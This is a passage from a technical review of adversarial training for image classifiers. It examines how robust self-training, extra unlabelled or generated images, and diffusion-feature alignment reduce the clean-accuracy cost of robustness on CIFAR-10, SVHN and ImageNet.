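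The Gaussian theorems of Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues do cover classification, finite unlabelled samples and wrong pseudo-labels. Their closed-form errors show that self-training lowers the standard error there too, from 0.6% to almost zero in the million-coordinate example. But the theorems apply to the averaging rule, which doesn't sacrifice clean accuracy for robustness, so they can't show that RST would restore the clean accuracy an adversarially trained classifier loses.

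## CIFAR-10 experiments with fewer labels and with unlabelled images

If adversarial training loses accuracy because data is scarce, the drop should shrink as the training set grows, and robust self-training should recover some of the lost accuracy from unlabelled images. Experiments on CIFAR-10 in 2019 and 2020 supported both predictions. Robust self-training gave higher clean accuracy than standard training for small perturbations, but its clean accuracy was still several percentage points lower at the usual radius of 8/255.

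### Training on subsets of CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on the full set and on six smaller subsets, the smallest with 1,250 images. At each size they compared standard training with adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255. Every network was a Wide ResNet 40-2, a fairly small image classifier, and classified all its unaltered training images correctly. Most of the adversarially trained networks also got more than 98% of the perturbed training images right, so the differences on test images came from generalisation.

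The gap in clean error between standard and adversarial training narrowed as the subsets grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020. On all 50,000 images, standard training reached a clean accuracy of 94.63%, compared with 94.15% for adversarial training at a radius of 1/255 and 92.69% at 2/255.

The 2019 paper extrapolated these curves and concluded that more data should eliminate the trade-off on CIFAR-10. But the curves end at 50,000 images, where the gap at 2/255 is still 1.94 points, and part of that gap could remain however much data is added. Even if the whole gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, reducing it to about half a point will take 800,000 images. The gap at 1/255 is even harder to interpret because it is only 0.48 points, each accuracy is an average over two training runs, and the 10,000 test images alone give each accuracy a sampling error of about 0.2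 points.

The experiment also leaves out the radius of 8/255 that most CIFAR-10 studies use. Raghunathan and colleagues explain that their small network could fit perturbed training images only at small radii. Using only small radii largely rules out limited capacity as an explanation, but the curves don't cover the radius at which the loss is largest.

In the 2019 experiments on MNIST, adversarial training gave lower clean error than standard training. The experiments used subsets of 120 to 60,000 digits and a perturbation radius of 0.3, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The advantage was largest on the smallest subsets and shrank as the data grew. It depended on the network's initialisation, which strongly affected adversarial training but not standard training.

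MNIST therefore resembles the staircase with no slope, because a simple function that thresholds each pixel undoes most of the adversary's changes. Both methods also have almost zero error on the full dataset, so the gap between them must nearly close, whatever its cause.

### Half a million extra images

To test robust self-training (RST) on CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues needed unlabelled images similar to the labelled ones, which they took from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small colour pictures gathered by entering keywords into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, so the unlabelled images resemble the labelled ones more closely than they would in most applications. But most of the pictures show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the keywords don't reliably identify the ones that do.

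Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a network to recognise the ten classes plus an eleventh class for everything else. It distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other pictures with 93.8% accuracy. After removing near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images, they kept the 50,000 pictures that the network most confidently assigned to each class. This gave them 500,000 images, ten times as many as in the labelled training set. They estimate that 90–95% of these images are relevant, with errors especially common among those labelled as frogs and deer.

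This filtering makes the results harder to interpret. The selection network was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, so the choice of "unlabelled" images depends partly on those labels. Choosing the most confident predictions also favours typical pictures, so the extra set probably has too few difficult ones. In the linear theory, unlabelled inputs from the wrong distribution weaken the guarantee on standard error.

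Carmon and colleagues tested one kind of mismatch by replacing some or all of the selected extra images with random ones from Tiny Images. With 20% replaced, RST performed about as well as with the full selected set. With 50% replaced, it still improved robustness noticeably, and with all of them replaced the benefit was negligible. A moderate number of irrelevant images therefore does little harm, but the test does not show whether a shortage of difficult images matters.

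### TRADES

Carmon and colleagues used TRADES for the robust training step. Zhang and colleagues proposed this method in the paper that contains the striped example. For each training image it minimises

−log p(y | x) + β · max over x′ in T(x) of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′) )

where p(· | x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x. The KL divergence measures how much two such lists differ, and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards the correct label on the original image. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction is correct. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty, and Carmon and colleagues set it to 6.

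Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the worst perturbation. The first term is 0.105 and the weighted penalty is 1.358, for a total of 1.46. If only the probability on the original image changes, falling to 0.7, the terms become 0.357 and 0.130, and the total falls to 0.49. TRADES therefore favours a less confident network whose predictions are more stable.

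### Results at a radius of 8/255

In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues compared seven methods on the full labelled set. All used a Wide ResNet 28-10, which is much larger than the network in the subset experiments.

| Method | Extra images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 0.8% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training | None | 45.8% | 87.3% |
| TRADES | None | 55.4% | 84.0% |
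| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 0.3% | 96.4% |
| Robust consistency training | 500,000 | 56.5% | 83.2% |
| RST with adversarial training | 500,000 | 58.5% | 91.8% |
| RST with TRADES | 500,000 | 63.1% | 89.7% |

RST improved both clean and robust accuracy with either robust training method. It recovered slightly more than half of the clean accuracy that each method had lost relative to standard training. This comparison favours RST, though, because the standard network was not trained on the 500,000 extra images.

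At equal data, the right reference for RST is standard self-training, which uses the extra images without perturbing them.

| Robust training method | Cost with labelled images only | Cost with the extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 7.9 points | 4.6 points |
| TRADES | 11.2 points | 6.7 points |

On this measure, eleven times as many images cut the cost by about 40%. (Carmon and colleagues give TRADES a clean accuracy of 84.9%, which would lower its original cost to 10.3 points.)

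The linear theorem guarantees more than this, namely that RST is at least as accurate on unaltered inputs as the model that supplied the pseudo-labels. In Carmon and colleagues' experiment, that model had a clean error of 4.0%, while RST with TRADES had 10.3%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because image classification doesn't meet its assumptions, but it shows that the guarantee does not carry over at this radius.

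Wrong pseudo-labels are unlikely to explain the remaining drop in clean accuracy, because standard self-training also used them and still raised clean accuracy. Shorter training may explain a little of it. Carmon and colleagues ran standard self-training for 156,000 updates but RST with TRADES for only 39,000, because each adversarial update takes much more computation. They expected longer training to help, though probably not dramatically.

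Network size seems to matter too. With TRADES and no extra images, the smaller Wide ResNet 40-2 reached 81.3% clean accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the larger network under similar settings. In standard training, the two architectures differ by only 0.6 points. Part of the drop in clean accuracy at 8/255 therefore appears to come from limited capacity, which more images would not remove.

Robust consistency training, which assigns no pseudo-labels to the extra images, had slightly lower clean accuracy than TRADES trained without extra images. The extra images thus raised clean accuracy only when they had pseudo-labels from the standard model. In the three-coordinate regression example, RST likewise needed both the pseudo-labels and the invariance constraints.

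Interpolated adversarial training, which trains on blends of images, can also raise clean accuracy without extra images. Raghunathan and colleagues list its clean accuracy as 93.6% and its robust accuracy as 45.1%, almost the same robustness as ordinary adversarial training. It used a different network, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the training procedure causes some of the loss in clean accuracy usually blamed on adversarial training.

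### How strong the attacks were

Reported robust accuracy, unlike clean accuracy, depends on the attack used to measure it. It is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might find perturbations that the first one missed.

The figures in the comparison of seven methods seem to come from attacks of different strength. Carmon and colleagues measured 63.1% for RST with TRADES under 20-step attacks, and 62.5% under a stronger attack tuned against their own network, with 40 steps and five random starts. The 55.4% for TRADES alone matches their result under the stronger attack. Their two 20-step attacks on TRADES gave 55.8% and 56.6%. RST leads by 6.5 to 7.3 points under matching attacks, instead of 7.7, so the inconsistency makes little difference.

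An even longer search could lower measured accuracy further. Carmon and colleagues cite another group's robust network whose accuracy fell from 57.4% to 52.9% under an attack with 1,000 restarts, measured on a tenth of the test set. They tried up to 20 restarts on their own network, which lowered its accuracy only to 62.3%.

Without extra images, robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. When Carmon and colleagues trained with TRADES on labelled images alone, robust accuracy fell late in training while clean accuracy kept rising. This robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues studied, did not occur with the extra images. Early stopping might therefore have produced some of RST's 12.7-point gain in robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training.

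Early stopping does not explain the gain in clean accuracy. The early-stopped network had a clean accuracy of 84.5%, and a run with different settings that overfitted badly reached 85.8%. Both are well below the 89.7% of RST with TRADES.

### Smaller radii and fewer labels

At small radii, RST did better than standard training on unaltered images. These are the results of Raghunathan and colleagues for the smaller network, trained on all 50,000 labelled images:

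| Radius | Clean accuracy: standard, adversarial, RST | Robust accuracy: adversarial, RST |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.63%, 94.15%, 95.58% | 85.59%, 88.74% |
| 2/255 | 94.63%, 92.69%, 95.15% | 77.87%, 83.50% |

RST satisfies the theorem's inequality here, since its clean accuracy is 0.95 and 0.52 points higher than standard training's. However, Raghunathan and colleagues give no result for standard self-training at these radii or with this network. With the larger network, standard self-training improved on standard training by 0.4 points, so the extra images alone could account for much of RST's gain. It is therefore unknown, even for these weak perturbations, whether RST removed the whole loss in clean accuracy relative to standard self-training on the same data.

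They also reduced the labelled set to as few as 5,000 images while keeping the extra images. RST had a lower clean error than standard training at every size, with a relative reduction of up to 20% on small subsets. Compared with adversarial training, its gain in clean accuracy was about three times as large on small subsets as on large ones, and its gain in robust accuracy was about 15 points on small subsets and 5 points on large ones.

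A finite-sample explanation predicts this pattern, because unlabelled images should help most when labelled ones are scarce. But the network that selected the extra images was trained on all 50,000 labels. The networks trained with 5,000 labels therefore benefited indirectly from the other 45,000, so the measured advantage on small subsets is probably too large.

Carmon and colleagues varied the number of labels at a radius of 8/255, adding the remaining CIFAR-10 images to the unlabelled set. With 8,000 labels, RST matched the robust accuracy of the best method that used all 50,000 labels and no extra images. With 2,000 labels, it was only about two points lower. They acknowledge that their selection network had been trained on every label, but doubt that this affected the results much.

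When labels were scarce, the RST network was slightly more accurate on clean images than the model that supplied its pseudo-labels. The inequality from the linear theorem can therefore hold at 8/255 too, although it fails with all 50,000 labels. This is probably because a model trained on 2,000 labels makes many mistakes, and training on over half a million images corrects enough of them to outweigh the accuracy lost to robust training. Standard self-training would presumably correct them too, so this result does not show that robust training no longer reduces accuracy.

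The effect of adding more unlabelled images is less clear. In another experiment by Carmon and colleagues, 100,000 extra images gave about half the robustness gain of 500,000. With 40,000, the network did worse than one trained without extra images, probably because the researchers used the same training settings for every amount. They decline to extrapolate from these results.

### Rotations and translations

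Raghunathan and colleagues also tested an adversary that rotates an image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to about 10% of its size. To find the worst case, they tried every combination of 31 rotations, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. During training, they perturbed each image with either one random combination or the worst of ten random ones.

| Method | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
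|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.2% | 94.6% |
| One random perturbation | 67.7% | 95.1% |
| Worst of ten | 73.9% | 95.0% |
| RST, one random perturbation | 70.9% | 95.8% |
| RST, worst of ten | 75.1% | 95.8% |

Here robust training slightly improved clean accuracy even without extra images, so there was no loss for RST to recover. Raghunathan and colleagues wanted to know whether RST would undo the improvement by pulling the network back towards the standard model. With RST, clean accuracy rose by another 0.7 to 0.8 points. They again give no result for standard self-training, so this gain may come from the extra images alone.

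As in the staircase example with no slope, teaching the model a correct invariance did not reduce its accuracy. Ordinary photographs often include tilted and off-centre objects, so training on them may help on ordinary test images. Tiny adversarial changes to every pixel are much rarer in ordinary photographs.

### House numbers with the labels removed

The extra images for CIFAR-10 have no true labels, so it is hard to tell how much worse pseudo-labels are than true ones for training. This can be measured on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with about 73,000 core training images and 531,000 extra ones, all labelled. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from the extra images, applied RST with a radius of 4/255, and compared the result with robust training on the true labels.

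| Training data | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| The same, plus 531,000 unlabelled images | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| All 604,000 images with true labels | 86.4% | 97.5% |

The unlabelled images raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points, and restoring their true labels added only another 0.4, so most of the benefit came from the images themselves. Because all three networks had robust training, these figures show how much the extra data improved a robust network, but not how far it remained below a standard network trained on the same images.

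The SVHN dataset includes the extra set, so Carmon and colleagues did not need a selection network to assemble it, and label information from such a network cannot explain the gain. However, the extra images are easier to classify than the core ones, which probably made the pseudo-labels more accurate than on a typical unlabelled collection.

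## Generated training images: how much of the cost remains at scale

Adding half a million pictures from Tiny Images to the training data reduced the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 40%. To test whether more data would remove the rest, researchers used image generators, which can produce as many training images as needed. With 20 million generated images and long training, the loss at a radius of 8/255 falls from about 12 percentage points to under 4 for one widely used network. Beyond about a million images, most of the improvement has come from longer training, larger networks and better use of the generator.

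### Images and labels that both come from models

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used RST with generated images instead of collected ones. They generated a million images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. The model was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They labelled the generated images using a classifier with standard training and 95.68% accuracy, then trained a robust network on the original and generated images together.

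A collected image adds new information about what photographs look like, whereas a generator trained only on the training set adds only its built-in assumptions about them. In the three-coordinate regression example, RST depends on how much the first two coordinates vary. The single training point, (0, 0, 1), shows no variation in either, so copies of it would give RST no basis for choosing between robust solutions. A generator whose assumptions happened to match the true variances would help as much as real unlabelled data.

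Gowal and colleagues checked whether their generator was copying its training images. For each of 10,000 generated images, they found the most similar image among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. This was a training image 29.3% of the time and a test image, which the generator had never seen, 29.2% of the time. When they made images by blending pairs of training images instead, the most similar image was a training image 90% of the time.

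The benefit of generated images still depends heavily on the generator's training data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested this on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small training pictures in 200 classes. Robust training without generated images gave 51.6% clean accuracy. Adding images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 53.6%, and adding images from one trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 65.2%. All three networks trained for the same number of epochs, so longer training does not explain the difference.

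### Clean accuracy with up to 50 million generated images

Wang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model that generates images of a chosen class, which then serves as the label. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard. AutoAttack runs four attacks with no settings to tune and counts an image as robustly classified only if all four fail.

In the next table, every model is a Wide ResNet 28-10 trained with TRADES at a radius of 8/255 for the same length of time. The clean accuracy is the highest reached during training. Standard training on the 50,000 original images gives this architecture a clean accuracy of 96.15%.

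| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Points below standard training | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 11.6 | 54.37% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 10.0 | 55.71% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 8.0 | 58.85% |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 6.4 | 59.91% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 5.4 | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 5.0 | 63.35% |
| 5 million | 91.15% | 5.0 | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 91.17% | 5.0 | 64.27% |
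| 50 million | 91.24% | 4.9 | 64.53% |

The accuracy lost to robust training more than halves with half a million images, then almost stops falling. But the flat part of the curve is weak evidence about the value of more data. Each run lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 images, so it used 20 million images in total, about 14 million of them generated, and left out most of the 50-million set.

Longer training helps once there are enough images. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised clean accuracy from about 91.3% to 92.5%, leaving a gap in clean accuracy of roughly 3.7 points. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, doubling the training time slightly lowered both accuracies.

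Accuracy on the training images explains the difference. Without generated images, the network's robust accuracy ended up nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. As Wang and colleagues added generated images, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose. They attribute the lack of further progress after 500,000 images to the network's limited capacity. By then, the problem has shifted from generalising to fitting the data.

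The 3.7-point accuracy gap compares networks trained on different data, because the reference network was trained without generated images. If generated images raised the accuracy of standard training by 1.2 points, as Tiny Images did, the gap would be nearly 5 points.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on how heavily training weights robustness. With a million generated images, lowering the weight β of the TRADES penalty from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 91.1% to 92.5% and reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.4% to 62.3%.

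The gap is larger on CIFAR-100, which divides the same number of training images among 100 classes. Standard training reaches 80.5% with this architecture. Robust training reaches 68.1% with a million generated images, and 72.6% with 50 million and four times as many epochs. The larger gap could come from having fewer images per class or from classes that look more alike.

### Scaling laws for robust training

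Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict where these gains would end. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants (this β is not the TRADES weight). As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero and the loss approaches the floor E.

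They let B and E depend on image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The FID compares the statistics of a standard network's features for generated and real images, and is zero when those statistics match. The fitted floor was 0.56 for one of their best generators, which had an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for perfect images. A second formula gave 0.55 and 0.52. On either estimate, perfect images would remove only a small part of the floor.

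Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. This is a long extrapolation, since their best network reached 73.71%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

The formula can't be used to predict where clean accuracy would level off, because L is the TRADES loss, which adds the loss on unaltered images to a penalty for instability. But the trained networks give some indication. The best one, with 94 layers and 500 million training samples, reached 93.68% clean accuracy, compared with 93.25% for the best network of Wang and colleagues, which used 50 million generated images. The extra computation raised robust accuracy by three points and clean accuracy by less than half a point.

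### Altered images that also fool people

A plateau below 100% would be unavoidable if some attacks change what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that AutoAttack had caused their best network to misclassify. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 classified the altered versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

Every person did at least 21% worse on the altered images than on the originals. An altered image counted as valid if two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because a picture of a horse, for example, now looked like a deer. The others no longer showed anything clearly.

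If people classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on all the altered images would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The agreement is suggestive, but three colleagues are a small sample. They also misclassified some of the originals, so the attack did not cause all their mistakes.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimated accuracy for people rises to 96.46%. Most of the network's failures under attack therefore involve images that people can still recognise.

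An adversary with a radius of 8/255 therefore seems able to change the correct label of about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, which makes those perturbations inconsistent. This does not show whether they reduce clean accuracy. Given the distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured, a horse altered to look like a deer is still some way from any real photograph of a deer in the dataset. In principle, a classifier could label the altered image a horse and still classify every real deer correctly, but it would have to separate the two classes differently from how people do.

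Such a boundary is probably hard to learn, and Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training attacks can also create invalid images. When an attack makes a horse look like a deer, TRADES pushes the network to give the same answer to the original and altered images, which may make it less sure of both animals. If so, label-changing perturbations could reduce clean accuracy even where a perfect classifier exists.

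### Learning from the generator's internal features

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) showed that networks had still not extracted all the useful information from the original images. Its method uses the diffusion model as a teacher as well as a source of images. When a diffusion model removes noise from a picture, its inner layers compute features that describe what the picture shows. Huang and colleagues train the classifier to match these features, which they call alignment. They add a term to the robust training loss that rewards the classifier when its features for an attacked image match the diffusion model's features for the original image with a little noise added. Classifying a new image doesn't require the diffusion model, so the method adds no computation after training.

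The next table compares robust training with and without alignment. The radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A ViT (vision transformer) is a network that treats an image as a sequence of small patches. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy: without, with alignment | AutoAttack accuracy: without, with alignment |
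|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 34-10 | None | 84.62%, 89.18% | 55.27%, 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 28-10 | 1 million | 91.12%, 92.32% | 63.35%, 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 28-10 | 20 million | 92.44%, 93.17% | 67.31%, 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21%, 93.26% | 66.41%, 67.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35%, 95.13% | 71.31%, 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet 28-10 | 1 million | 68.34%, 69.85% | 35.72%, 36.27% |
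| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.53%, 69.95% | 36.52%, 37.43% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91%, 74.53% | 49.40%, 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40%, 76.30% | 54.34%, 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | None | 73.75%, 76.23% | 51.62%, 52.95% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67%, 76.86% | 54.88%, 55.53% |

The first row matters most for explaining the loss of clean accuracy. Alignment raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points without extra training images, and the diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier. Ordinary adversarial training had evidently left some of the information in those images unused. The benefit is smaller for networks that also train on generated images, as expected if both methods supply much the same information.

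The effect of alignment depends on the teacher. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with a million generated images was 62.6%, lower than without any alignment.

The most accurate CIFAR-10 network in the table, a robust transformer, reaches 95.13% on unaltered images, one point below the standardly trained Wide ResNet 28-10. A fairer comparison would be with a standardly trained transformer, which might do better than the Wide ResNet. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) reports 97.88% clean accuracy and zero AutoAttack accuracy for a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Unlike the robust transformer, that network uses larger patches and was pretrained on other images. Robust training probably lowers the transformer's clean accuracy by between one and three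 points.

On ImageNet, the robust networks started from weights pretrained on other images. Four million generated images raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points for ConvNeXt and by 0.9 points for the transformer. The tables don't include versions of these networks fine-tuned with standard training, so they don't show how much clean accuracy robust training still loses.

### Much larger collections of real images

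Generated images all derive from a limited set of real ones, so models trained on billions of real images are a useful comparison. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of images a model classifies correctly at first but gets wrong after an alteration. On their fitted line, this rate falls by about 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data, from 36% for the smallest training sets to 23% for the largest.

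Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so this slope partly reflects model size. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. Data quality mattered too. The DINOv2 models, trained on a curated collection, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

These results concern a different kind of robustness, to visible alterations such as coloured geometric masks, added objects, noise and changes of artistic style, which were not designed for the model under test. The scaling trend is also not a comparison of adversarial and standard training, so it can't show whether the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training shrinks with more real images.

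### Which causes could explain the remaining gap

On CIFAR-10, most of the original drop in accuracy comes from difficulty in generalising from 50,000 images. For the Wide ResNet 28-10, generated images and longer training remove about two thirds of the drop, and alignment reduces the rest to 3.0 points, all without new photographs.

Network size and training time account for part of the remaining gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust training. With a million generated images and equal training, a network with seven times as many parameters gained 0.9 points of clean accuracy. A larger network would also do better under standard training, so the gap may have narrowed by less than 0.9 points.

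Imperfect images seem to matter less, at least as measured by FID. When Wang and colleagues improved the FID from 35.5 to 2.5, clean accuracy rose from 88.9% to 91.0%, and a further improvement to 1.8 added less than 0.2 points. But FID is an average over many images and could miss a shortage of unusual ones. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that their quality may not be the main reason they help.

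One experiment by Gowal and colleagues comes close to separating these causes. They used images from a generator called BigGAN in place of real photographs and tested networks on 10,000 new BigGAN images at a radius of 8/255. When the training images also came from BigGAN, networks of every size they tried could reach a robust error close to zero. Their standard error, and therefore any loss of clean accuracy, must also have been close to zero. However, BigGAN images are less varied than photographs and probably easier to classify.

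Repeating this with a modern diffusion model would be more informative. Researchers could draw training sets of 50,000 to 100 million images from it, use each set to train networks of several sizes with and without adversarial training, and test them on new images from the same model. Imperfect images could not affect the result, because training and test images would have the same source. If the accuracy gap between the two kinds of training fell to zero as the training set grew, the likely cause would be finite data, whereas a gap that levelled off lower for larger networks would suggest limited capacity. If the gap levelled off at the same value for every network size and shrank only with a smaller perturbation radius, the likely cause would be perturbations that change the correct label, and people could check this by classifying the perturbed images.
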